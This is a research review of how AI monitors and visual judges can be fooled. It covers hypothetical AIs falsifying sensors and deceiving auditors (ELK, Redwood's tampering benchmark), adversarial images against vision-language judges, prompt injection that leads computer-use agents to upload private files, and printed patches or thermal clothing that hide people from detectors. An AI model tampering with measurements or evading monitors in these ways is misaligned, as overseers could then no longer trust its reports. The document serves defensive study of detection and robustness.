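ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers an AI capable enough that the owners can't put any useful limit on q. The owners might install extra sensors whose readings the AI isn't asked to predict, and show those readings to the people who label the training cases. But a human simulator could take the extra readings into account if the AI noticed the sensors or inferred them from the owners' past behaviour, even without knowing exactly what they were.

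Another proposal is to train the AI to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then ask it to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody has built. The AI would have trained only on real sensors, so its answers about imaginary ones might be meaningless. Also, if the AI would have found and tampered with any sensor the owners installed, the correct prediction may be a false reading.

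People could also investigate afterwards, for example by building an X-ray machine to check that the diamond is there, but this fails if the AI has also corrupted the instruments that record the result. The owners might rely on the AI's own sensors, assuming it would not want to blind itself. ARC replies that the AI could by then be acting through other tools or copies of itself, or could alter the readings so that they stayed useful to it but looked harmless to people.

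An experiment designed by an AI might itself tamper with the sensors and create evidence of a problem that had not existed. One could trust only short experiments, on the assumption that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than creating it. ARC gives a hypothetical counterexample in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Undoing 200 steps of tampering would then take only 10 steps, but undoing 2,100 would take 200. An experiment long enough to expose the longer tampering would therefore also be long enough to tamper with untouched sensors, which would make the most thorough tampering the hardest to distinguish from none.

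ARC also considers looking for hidden tampering that resembles botched tampering people can see. This could work if a small change to successful tampering usually made it fail visibly, but not if any small change stopped the tampering altogether, because there would then be no visible version to compare.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests checking sensor readings against earlier ones. If a thief puts up a screen showing a false image of a guarded diamond, readings from before the screen went up can help expose it. The method can't work, even in principle, if the screen was there from the start, because there are no genuine readings to compare against.

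ARC claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. They don't contradict the majority-vote theorem, because they occur in systems that exceed its limit on corruption. For the arm and the tray, a second camera would probably help, as long as the arm couldn't block both views with one movement. A record that showed the gap and that the arm couldn't influence would satisfy the theorem's other condition.

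### A benchmark for detecting tampering

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system alters measurements so that an outcome looks good when it is not. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets to test whether a detector could recognise tampering (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*). Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't receive in training. When every measurement is positive, the example is a real positive if the desired outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

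| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program leaves the "diamond" in the vault | Shine, hardness and the vault's printed description | The program removes the diamond and falsifies all three |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Three checks by an auditor, such as calling the bank | The AI misses the target and deceives the auditor |
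| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list | Three features that an edited version should have if it does | Other conditions lead to similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of five to ten tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and each test uses two equal numbers |

The datasets include a trusted set, whose examples are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, where some measurements are wrong. The researchers began with language models trained to predict the measurements, hoping that a model would have to represent the real outcome to predict them well. They then looked for that representation, mostly with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values.

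The researchers' most successful method used failed tampering attempts. If an AI replaces the footage from only one of two cameras, the recordings will disagree. The researchers trained a probe to separate trusted examples from examples with conflicting measurements, then tested whether it could also recognise cases where all the measurements had been falsified consistently. A second method, the "dirtiness" probe, learned to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. A third removed information about whether all the measurements were positive before training a probe on the trusted set. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the whole model but withheld the combined verdict on untrusted examples whose measurements were all positive.

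The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.50. On the diamond dataset, the probe for signs of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. With thresholds intended to let through 5% of fake positives, the tampering probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the best methods score close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they score far from it.

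Results were worse on the other datasets. On the stories, all three probing methods beat the simple baselines but remained far from perfect. On text properties, the probe for signs of tampering and the dirtiness probe also beat the baselines. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. Failed tampering doesn't leave strong evidence in the last two datasets, so the best method had less evidence to use. That may be a flaw in the datasets or a sign that the method won't work on many real problems.

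Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later tried a different approach on the same benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They train a model to learn several concepts that agree on the training data but confidently disagree on some new examples. In the vault, two such concepts would be "the diamond is present" and "the measurements show a diamond". They report competitive performance without using any measurements from the untrusted set. This could help where those measurements are missing or too unreliable to learn from, but someone still needs a reason to prefer one concept over the others.

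The benchmark provides only indirect evidence about cameras. A detector reading the diamond examples has the whole program and could in principle work out where the diamond went, but a visual judge may have only footage in which the crucial gap is hidden. Roger and colleagues suggest that one video could serve as many measurements, because a convincing fake has to keep many details consistent, but their datasets don't test this.

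No system in these experiments tried to avoid detection, either. The researchers wrote or generated the examples in advance, so the scores don't show what would happen if an AI trained against the detector. The diamond results may also depend on patterns specific to the dataset. Replacing the programming keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models relied little on their prior training on code.

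### Conditions for tampering in practice

If the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, choosing by appearance will, by definition, give the wrong one. This applies whether a training algorithm makes the choice or a person compares two finished controllers by their judge scores. If nobody uses the judge's verdicts for training or selection, this argument gives no reason to expect the arm to drift towards misleading poses, though other things might cause it to.

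The system must also be able to find and carry out a misleading policy. A robot arm can find the hovering pose by trial and error without understanding cameras. Finding every sensor in a building and keeping the false readings consistent would take far more knowledge and access. The SmartVault arguments are therefore most relevant to systems that can predict their overseers' behaviour and act in places their overseers don't watch.

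The amount of optimisation also matters. Everitt and colleagues show that choosing randomly among high-scoring states, rather than always seeking the highest score, can limit the harm if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Training on human demonstrations before using rewards may give overseers an initial period in which they understand what the system is doing. Roger and colleagues imagine obtaining a trusted set this way. Later reward training could still introduce tampering.

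An inflated score is also weak evidence about its cause. Lang and colleagues give an example in which even the truly best policy looks better than it is because the evaluator can't see everything. To show that training caused the inflation, researchers would have to compare the system with an earlier version or with one that received better feedback. Some of the experiments on trained systems described later make such comparisons.

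## Experiments with altered images and screens

Controlled experiments can show how much falsifying an image increases a model's errors. Researchers first need to measure the model's errors on unaltered images, because current models still misread some of them.

### Errors on unaltered images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People working alone without tools answered about 91% correctly on the 136 original questions, from which the researchers derived the rest.

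Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The largest group, 31% of all errors, involved a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% were miscounts. Judging whether a cube is in a tray or beside it also depends on perceiving position. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned these causes, but Gemini 4 Carbon attributed nearly the same share, 72%, to perception.

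The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results show what kinds of mistakes remain but not how often a monitor would make them in ordinary use.

Kelly and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which a model passed a group of four closely related questions only if it answered each one correctly four times. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only groups, but only 64% to 89% of the groups with images. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

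Asking the same judge again would correct only some of these errors, because on average about half of the shortfall on the strict test came from questions that a model failed on every try. A second model would not reliably catch them either. Of the 18 models, 15 failed one spatial question, though the three similar questions in its group caused few errors. Even without tampering, a robot arm could end up in a pose that most judges misread.

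### Photographs that models mistake for something else

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested whether an outsider could cause such misreadings on purpose. They altered photographs slightly so that a model would process them as a different picture while a person still saw the original. They had no access to the internals of the commercial models, so they calculated the changes on public image models and relied on them also working on the commercial ones. They used a technique about ten years old to find out how much an unsophisticated attacker could achieve. Most tests limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255 of the full range, a common limit, though the changes could still be noticeable in high-resolution pictures.

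The study covered six vision-language models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

One test used 90 altered photographs of ten public figures. GPT and Claude refuse to identify people, so the researchers tested the other four models. These named the attacker's chosen person in 22% to 54% of cases and failed to name the right person in 84% to 96%. The second range includes any mistakes the models would have made on the original photographs. Even so, hiding what a picture shows seems to be much easier than making a model report one particular thing instead. Hiding may be enough to get a person past a surveillance monitor, but making a judge answer "in the tray" requires a specific false reading.

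Another test concerned content filters. Three image generators refused every request to redraw ten explicit pictures as cartoons. When the researchers submitted 100 altered versions, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of them, depending on the generator and what the alteration was meant to resemble. Two commercial nudity detectors flagged all the originals with high confidence and none of the altered versions. The detector results are some of the most direct evidence about monitors, because flagging pictures is all these detectors do.

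The six models also judged whether eight altered photographs of well-known historical events were genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials, and a Gemini model did so in every trial. In a single demonstration with a larger alteration, five of the six models repeatedly said that an acne drug that causes birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave the correct warning.

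The researchers chose the pictures by hand, and success varied with the choice, for example with whether the two people in an identity test were of the same sex and race. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an attack on an arbitrary picture would succeed. But a real attacker could also choose carefully and test several versions privately before using one. Private testing is easy with a public chatbot but harder with a monitor whose verdicts the attacker never sees.

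### Honest answers about the wrong picture

Alignment training teaches a model behaviours such as telling the truth and refusing harmful requests. The models in the ETH Zurich experiments answered honestly and did not knowingly break their rules, but they misperceived their inputs. More training in honesty would not correct that misperception, and training to refuse harmful requests only helps if the model recognises the harmful content.

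The ETH Zurich group describes a hypothetical attacker who can choose what the model perceives while everyone else sees a different picture. Even this attacker can only get answers that an honest model would give to some picture. For example, no image will make a model with web search name a living celebrity when a user asks who died today. This limit gives little protection to a judge that answers only yes or no. If the judge is asked whether a cube is in a tray, the attacker only needs to make it perceive a picture of a cube in a tray, because "yes" is the honest answer to that picture.

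A longer answer can expose the deception. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes, it named a brand that did not appear in the photograph. Similarly, a judge that had to describe the tray, the cube and the gripper before giving its verdict might mention something absent from the footage. Someone would still have to check the description against the recording, and a narrowly worded question can keep such details out of the answer.

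Text in the image also limited the attack. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model read the surrounding text and the attack failed. Altering the whole screenshot could work, but the model still gave the right name when the question pointed it to the text. Pictures of medicine boxes needed an alteration four times as large. Faint changes may therefore be less effective on screenshots full of text than on camera footage of a robot, which may contain no text.

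Giving the model another tool may not help if the tool reads the same altered file. An altered photograph of Donald Trump led Google's reverse image search to return results about Elon Musk. Two parts of one system can also interpret the same file differently. In the content-filter tests, the part that decided whether to accept a request apparently responded to the false content, while the part that drew the new picture reproduced the real content.

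### Tests of visual judges

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) attacked models acting as judges, trying to get pictures higher scores than they deserved. In the quality setting, the judges scored how well a computer-generated picture matched a written description. In the safety setting, they scored how well a harmful picture complied with a content policy, so a high score meant "safe".

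The judges used three scoring methods:

- **Probability of an answer.** The judge considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture matches the description, and the probability it gives to the favourable answer becomes the score.
- **Several smaller questions.** The system splits the description or policy into parts, asks about each one and combines the answers.
- **Direct rating.** The judge writes a number, sometimes with an explanation.

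The attacker knew how the judge worked but could change only the picture. In the main tests, the attacker also had white-box access to the judge's model, either LLaVA-1.5-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both small and openly available. The strongest attack made faint changes, within a budget of 8/255, that caused the model to detect evidence of desirable content. It changed average scores out of 100 as follows, with 750 pictures in each setting.

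| Setting | Scoring method | Change with LLaVA | Change with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Probability of an answer | +35.6 | +13.6 |
| Quality | Several smaller questions | +9.2 to +10.7 | +8.7 to +14.3 |
| Quality | Direct rating | +0.7 to +4.0 | +11.2 to +13.0 |
| Safety | Probability of an answer | +21.0 to +24.7 | +28.1 to +39.8 |
| Safety | Several smaller questions | +1.0 | +16.8 |
| Safety | Direct rating | +2.2 to +5.9 | +43.7 to +55.4 |

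No scoring method reliably resisted the altered pictures. Direct rating was fairly robust with LLaVA but was the weakest method with Qwen in the safety setting, where one average score rose from 27.9 to 83.3. Scores may have changed less in the quality setting partly because the unaltered pictures already averaged between 63 and 89, which left less room for them to rise.

The number of harmful pictures a system would accept depends on its threshold and on how much individual scores vary, so these averages don't show it. An average rise of four points would matter mainly for pictures just below the threshold, while a rise from 27.9 to 83.3 would probably put many pictures above any threshold near the middle of the scale.

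Simple alterations had much less effect. Adding random noise, black borders or boxes around objects mostly changed the quality scores by under one point, but blurring lowered Qwen's scores by as much as 12 points. According to Wang and colleagues, borders and boxes drew the model's attention away from the content and looked like defects. Writing the description on the picture raised one of LLaVA's scores by 7.9 points but barely affected most of the others. The text helped only when the judge treated it as evidence of what the picture showed.

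More sophisticated attacks borrowed from other research also had limited effect, because their goals didn't match the judge's task. Some were designed to make the model produce a particular description rather than give a high score. Others needed an ideal picture to imitate, which this setting lacked.

In earlier work, simple edits had appeared more effective. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested eight AI judges on 500 computer-generated pictures after changing the brightness, adding borders or boxes, or overlaying text. Boxes around objects raised the average score GPT-4o gave indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05. Overlaying the instruction the picture was supposed to follow had the most consistent effect, but it raised GPT-4.1's average scores by only 4% to 7%. Telling a judge to ignore superficial changes, or to reason step by step, reduced some of the effects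 but did not remove them.

Hwang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the average score for a type of picture rose at all. By that standard, an edit with no real effect would succeed about half the time by chance. The success rate was 67.65% for GPT-4o and 64.71% for GPT-4o-mini, which would correspond to 23 and 22 of 34 combinations of edit and picture type. The sizes of the largest increases are better evidence than these rates. The study also deliberately used pictures that matched their instructions poorly, which left more room for scores to rise and may explain some of the difference from the 2026 results.

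The strongest attack in the 2026 study transferred well within a model family. Alterations made with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen raised the quality scores given by the 32-billion-parameter version by 3.6 to 11.4 points. On GPT-5, three quality scores rose by 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues say the attack transfers robustly to commercial models, but the increases on GPT-5 are so small that they would rarely change a verdict.

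The ETH Zurich group had far more success against commercial models with an older technique, possibly because it had a different goal. Making a model recognise the wrong object exploits features that many image models share, whereas raising a score may depend more on how a particular model turns what it detects into a number. If so, an attacker would find it easier to make a judge model wrongly detect a cube in the tray than to make it give higher scores in general. Neither study tested this directly.

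Processing the picture first offered some protection. On one quality score, the attack raised Qwen's average from 75.4 to 89.0, and noise-removal software brought it down to 79.3. Random cropping worked almost as well until the researchers designed the alteration to account for it, which brought the score back up to 87.8. They did not report an adaptive attack on the noise remover, so its result applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

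### Instructions and deceptive content on screens

Computer-use agents have to read text on the screen and act on some of it, so an attacker can try to mislead them with ordinary words and buttons, without having to calculate changes to the pixels. Printed signs can mislead robots in the same way, as the next section describes.

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added deceptive pop-ups to two sets of computer tasks. Agents built on five models from 2024 clicked the pop-ups in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Clicking had no further effect, so the experiment measured distraction, not theft or damage.

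By default, the attacker knew the user's request to the agent, which a stranger buying an advertisement would not know. When the pop-up could not refer to that request, the attack's success rate fell by 61% in relative terms. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement or telling the agent to ignore pop-ups reduced the success rate by no more than a quarter. The success rate also counts steps rather than whole tasks.

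*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker less information and measured outcomes that were more serious. Its 306 test cases used imitations of a shop, a travel site, a news site, a messaging service and an email inbox. Each case contained a visible instruction to do something the user had not asked for, such as uploading a private file. The attacker did not know the user's request or how the agent worked. The researchers recorded whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it.

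Two agents had full control of a computer. The one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the malicious task in 17% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform, and the one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0% to 51%. Six agents that worked only in a web browser attempted the task in at least 94% of cases on the shop, travel and news sites, and one of them completed it every time on the shop site.

That last agent also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the same model had full control of a computer, it completed the malicious task on the shop site in only 32% of cases. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to extra protection in Anthropic's software, which may well be part of the reason. But the two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, and the browser agents could find the instruction in the page's underlying code, so the 100% figure does not reflect vision alone.

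The injected instruction was more effective when it resembled the user's task. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when its job was to reply to emails, but in 17% when its job was to summarise them. Sending a message is a normal part of replying to emails but not of summarising them. A monitor that looks for unexpected actions might also have difficulty detecting the most effective injections in this comparison, because they asked for something close to the agent's ordinary work.

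*DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) examines manipulation that leaves even fewer signs. It tests phone agents that have to choose from a list, for example by booking the cheapest room. The attacker can change only what an ordinary seller controls, such as a title or a picture. The agent finishes its task in the normal way but may choose the attacker's item. The benchmark has 1,000 clean cases and 36,672 altered ones, from seven commercial apps and three simulated ones. For the commercial apps, the researchers edited saved screenshots to avoid affecting real customers.

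An attack counted only if the agent chose the attacker's item on the altered screen but not in a matching run on the clean screen. This rule excluded choices the agent would have made anyway.

In one result from the commercial apps, the attack succeeded in 45.8% of runs, and agents completed a selection in 72.4% of runs, up from 42.0% without the attack. The injected content encouraged agents to explore less and choose sooner. A monitor that checked only for completion would have recorded the attack as a large improvement.

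| Study | Attacker's access | Agents tested | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yu and Yang | Could add pop-ups, and by default knew the user's request | Agents using five models from 2024 | Clicking the pop-up, counted per step |
| Cao and colleagues | Could add visible content, without knowing the request or the agent's design | Two computer-use and six browser agents | Completing the malicious task, with attempts counted separately |
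| Hu and colleagues | Could change ordinary app content such as titles and pictures | Phone agents using four frameworks and seven models | Choosing the attacker's item only when the screen was altered |

The success rates in these studies can't be ranked against one another. Getting a model to click on a pop-up is a much smaller achievement than getting it to send somebody a private file. The attackers also had different information, and the studies tested different models, most of which are now old.

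Other researchers have attacked screens with adversarial examples instead of readable content. The malicious image patches described by Aichberger and colleagues in 2025 are altered regions of an image on the screen. Cao and colleagues' WebInject changes a page's pixels so that an agent takes an action chosen by the attacker. Calculating such changes normally requires white-box access to the agent's model or a similar public model. Zhang, Yu and Yang note that such attacks need long computations and transfer less well to closed commercial models. Their pop-ups avoid these problems because any model that can read the screen can read the pop-up.

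### Detecting injected content

Warnings to the agent are easy to add but unreliable. In *VPI-Bench*, a warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced attacks for some combinations of agent and platform and increased them for others. Some agents recognised attacks without help. The more cautious of the two computer-use agents identified about two thirds of the attacks on the news site, but neither identified more than 16% of those in email.

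A separate detector can examine each screen before the agent acts. Hu and colleagues found that detectors caught far fewer injections when the altered content was inconspicuous. Processing the image to weaken the injection sometimes increased the attack's success. These results suggest that a detector's score on obvious injections is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can make injections look like ordinary content.

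False alarms also accumulate over a task, because an agent may take dozens of screenshots. Operator's monitor flagged about one harmless screen in 300. If alarms were independent, a harmless task with 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of at least one interruption. In practice, alarms probably cluster on certain pages, so they would interrupt fewer tasks, but some of them repeatedly.

Cost grows in the same way if a large model examines every screen. A smaller detector would reduce the cost and delay, but it might miss injections that can't be detected without understanding the user's task. Checking only risky actions, such as sending a file, would cost even less, but it wouldn't detect that an agent had chosen the wrong hotel room until the booking.

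Cao and colleagues propose, but did not test, a small guard model that compares each intended action with the user's request before the agent carries it out. The check could work even if the guard failed to recognise the injection, because uploading a private file has nothing to do with buying glasses. In the *DIBench* cases, the guard would also have to check the prices or ratings itself, because the user did want to book a room.

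### From agents to monitors

The screen experiments measured what the acting agent did, so the 86% and 100% figures don't measure how often a monitor would miss an attack. A monitor may easily flag such crude content. Zhang, Yu and Yang chose pop-ups that people would usually recognise and ignore, and Cao and colleagues say people can usually spot the injected instructions in their tests.

Manipulated choices are probably harder for a monitor to detect, because the screen, the action and the final confirmation can all look normal. To detect them, the monitor would need the original request and a reliable list of the alternatives. If it took that list from the same altered screenshot, it might accept the seller's false claim for the same reason the agent did.

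The researchers also monitored the agents themselves to check whether each attack had worked. In *VPI-Bench*, three language models read the record of the agent's actions and voted on whether it had completed the malicious task. Their verdicts matched human judgments in 95% of cases, but the researchers had told them exactly what the attacker wanted, which a monitor in normal use wouldn't know. In *DIBench*, separate software recorded which item the agent had selected, so the result did not depend on a model's interpretation of a screenshot. Neither group let the attacker target these checks.

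The altered-photograph experiments are closer to the task of a visual judge. For the tray example, they suggest that an attacker who can edit the video file has a realistic chance of misleading a judge built on a public model, and may also succeed against a commercial one. They don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Wang and colleagues had judges score single pictures, and the ETH Zurich group tested recognition and content filtering, also on still images. A judge reviewing a video would see the cube in many successive frames, and the attacker would have to make the judge misread it consistently across them.

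Outsiders can seldom edit the recording files, but whoever submits them can. The white-box results on open models are therefore more relevant to a monitor that receives files from the party it is checking than to one connected directly to a camera. A later section covers screenshots forged by agents.

A direct test of a screen monitor would show the agent and the monitor the same clean and altered screens. It would include runs in which the agent resisted the attack and runs in which it did not. The test would measure how many violations the monitor missed on each kind of screen and how many harmless runs the monitor stopped. The attacker would also need to be able to design content to fool the monitor, because an injection designed only to fool the agent may be easy for the monitor to detect.

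## Experiments with physical objects, robots and sensors

An attacker who cannot edit a recording may still be able to change what the camera films, for example with a printed pattern or an altered coat. The pattern or coat has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Most laboratory evidence concerns the person detectors in surveillance systems, which draw a box around each person in an image.

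### Printed patches

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a pattern that stopped a detector from recognising the person holding it. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro credit this work with establishing physical attacks directly against automated surveillance cameras in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026). Other researchers soon moved the patterns onto T-shirts, which fold as the wearer moves.

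A detector gives every candidate box a confidence score and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. The patch lowers the score of the box around its wearer below that threshold. Anyone watching the footage can still plainly see the wearer, often with a conspicuous pattern on their chest.

Much of the early physical evidence consisted of a few pictures of successful attacks. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice because isolated successes do not show when a patch fails. They add that people never pose the same way twice, so comparisons between patches are rarely fair. In their tests at the University of Adelaide, they used life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities and characters, with a screen that displayed one patch after another in the same position. They filmed the figures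 from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below.

They used YOLOv2, an old detector, so that they could compare their results with earlier work. For each frame they recorded the highest detection score, then averaged these scores for each patch. The baselines were a blank screen and a patch of random noise.

The new patches lowered the scores more than the 2019 design at most distances and angles. But the results varied sharply from one distance to the next, which Bagley and colleagues attribute partly to lighting and losses in the camera. Detection also became less reliable with distance when there was no patch, so the patch may not be the cause of a low score at 9 metres. With real people, both designs only partly suppressed detection, and they failed in most cases where the person shifted or turned.

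Bagley and colleagues designed their patterns to keep working when distance removes fine detail. In the photograph tests, they pasted patches onto pictures digitally and measured YOLOv2's average precision, which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. They set its score on unaltered photographs at 100%. Random noise lowered the score to 92%, the 2019 patch to 25% and the best new patch to 16%.

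Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also tested the 2019 design on YOLOv2, using the same collection of photographs, and reported a score of 6%. The two groups may have generated the patch or calculated the score differently. The gap between 25% and 6% for nominally the same attack is larger than many of the improvements reported in this field, so comparisons between papers deserve little weight.

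Yan and colleagues designed a patch to disturb several steps of the detection process at once, because a detector can sometimes recover from an error in one step. Volunteers wore printed patches in offices and corridors, and Yan and colleagues write that detection "completely fails" when they do. In controlled tests, however, the patch's success depended on distance and angle. They ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to each side). The patch worked best straight on and at 1 to 1.5 metres, and they call its success at the side angles acceptable.

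They describe 1.5 metres as far range. That may suit a camera at a door or a robot's workbench, but a camera covering a yard or a street usually films people from much farther away. The 180 trials therefore provide little evidence about general surveillance. They more closely match the tray example, where somebody could place a pattern at a known distance from a nearby fixed camera.

### Clothing in thermal images

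Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so ordinary printed colours generally have little effect on them. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made clothing that changes how warm parts of the body appear but looks normal to an ordinary camera.

The researchers targeted YOLOv9, a much newer detector than the one in the Adelaide tests, after training it further on thermal pictures. It detected people in unaltered pictures with an average precision of 0.95. Eight volunteers turned slowly on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera, half the time indoors and half outdoors. The researchers recorded 100 videos and took 6,000 frames from them, 2,000 for each of three kinds of clothing.

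| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Altered at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Designed to fool the detector | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The design therefore added about 73 percentage points to the miss rate indoors and 68 outdoors. Random alteration alone added 15 to 19 points, perhaps because the detector's training data included few people with cold patches on their bodies. The comparison with random clothing is one of the study's strengths because it separates the effect of the design from the effect of looking odd.

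In a separate test at 5 metres, the clothing worked in more than 77% of frames from every angle, whereas flat patterns, according to Zhu and colleagues, typically work only within about 50 degrees of straight on. With the wearer facing the camera, it worked in more than 78% of frames between 3 and 8 metres, but its effect dropped quickly beyond that. Fog and cloud made little difference. Hot weather could weaken the effect, because a body stands out less in a thermal image when its surroundings are nearly as warm. Crossing the arms over the chest cut the success rate to 61% for people standing and 56% for people sitting.

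Successive frames of one volunteer turning on the spot are very similar, so the number of people and videos matters more than the total of 6,000 frames. A test on eight volunteers wearing a few garments can show that the attack works, but not how well it would work across the range of bodies, coats and camera positions at a real site.

The miss rates also depend on the detector's threshold. Zhu and colleagues used 0.7, which is close to common practice, and found that the attack succeeded more often as the threshold rose. An owner could catch more disguised people by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

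### Detectors the attacker has not seen

The researchers got these results by designing the pattern against the same detector they then attacked. An outsider would seldom know which detector a site uses.

The thermal clothing was much less effective against other detectors. It hid people from YOLOv8, a close relative of its target, in 50% of frames, but from DINO, a detector with a different design, in only 19%. Clothing designed against several detectors at once, none of them YOLOv8 or DINO, raised these figures to 68% and 57%. These rates include any people the detectors would have missed in ordinary clothes.

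In photographs, the visible-light patches that Bagley and colleagues designed against YOLOv2 transferred well to the smallest versions of YOLOv5, lowering one version's score to 27%. The largest version still scored about 78%. They also tested the patches on unseen detectors in the physical setup, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". This admission is useful because a reader who saw only the photograph results would probably have expected the printed patches to transfer too.

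Yan and colleagues report stronger transfer. In their tests on photographs, all eight detectors scored below 45% against every patch. Their physical tests don't show that printed patches transfer equally well.

| | Bagley and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Thermal | Visible light |
| Detector attacked | YOLOv2 | YOLOv9 | Eight detectors in photographs |
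| Distances in the main physical test | 2 to 9 m | 3, 5 and 7 m | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m |
| Angles | Up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically | Full turn | Straight on and 30° to each side |
| Size of physical test | Six cardboard figures, plus trials with people | Eight people, 100 videos, 6,000 frames | 20 trials in each of nine settings |
| Physical result | Lower scores than the 2019 patch in most settings | 80% missed indoors, 77% outdoors | Strongest straight on and at 1 to 1.5 m |
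| Unseen detectors | Weak in physical tests | 19% to 50%, or 57% to 68% with clothing designed against several detectors | Below 45% accuracy, in photographs |

Knowing which detector is the target seems to matter more in the physical world than tests on photographs suggest. A pattern loses some of its effect at each step between the printer and the model, and one that only partly suits an unseen detector has less effect to lose. However, many commercial products use public detectors, so an attacker may be able to guess the target or try several. A later section covers tests on street cameras in service, where the attacker doesn't control the equipment.

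### Tracking over time

These are all percentages of frames, but a surveillance system rarely evaluates each frame separately. Most systems add a tracker, which links the boxes in successive frames to the same person. If the detector misses someone for a few frames, the tracker can estimate where that person has moved and resume the same track when the detector finds them again. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that, because of tracking, fooling a detector in one frame may have little practical effect.

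Suppose a person wearing the clothing from the thermal experiments stays in view for ten seconds, and the camera examines three frames a second. If the detector misses the person in 80% of frames, it still finds them in about six of the 30. A system that raises an alert after a single detection would probably catch them, but one that waits for five detections in a row to avoid false alarms would probably miss them. The same clothing could therefore succeed at one site and fail at another that uses an identical detector.

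This calculation treats the frames as roughly independent. In practice, misses cluster, because a person who is hard to detect in one frame will usually be in nearly the same position in the next. If a run of misses lasts longer than the tracker keeps a lost track, the system may start a new track when the detector finds the person again, and treat them as a new arrival.

Attackers can also target the tracker itself. Wiyatno and Xu showed in 2019 that a physical texture could disrupt tracking, and in 2024 *PapMOT* used printed patches against systems that follow several people at once. Some attacks make a tracker swap two people's identities or follow a person who doesn't exist. An operator would then see boxes around everyone in the picture, but the system's record of who went where would be wrong. Dela Cruz and colleagues think lasting confusion of this kind could be more serious than a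 more impressive attack on single frames.

A visual judge that sees the whole video may benefit similarly, because a pattern that hides the gap between the cube and the tray in the final frame may not hide it while the arm is approaching.

### A second kind of camera

A thermal camera detects heat and an ordinary camera detects visible light, so a disguise that works against one often fails against the other. The thermal clothing looks normal in visible light, so an ordinary person detector would probably still find its wearer. A printed patch may fool that detector but would probably not hide the wearer from a thermal camera. If only one camera detects a person, the disagreement can be a warning.

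How much protection this gives depends on how the system combines the two cameras. Suppose a disguise hides someone from the ordinary camera 80% of the time, the thermal camera misses them 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. If either camera can raise an alert, the system misses the person only 8% of the time. But if both cameras must agree, which would reduce false alarms, the system misses the person 82% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary camera alone.

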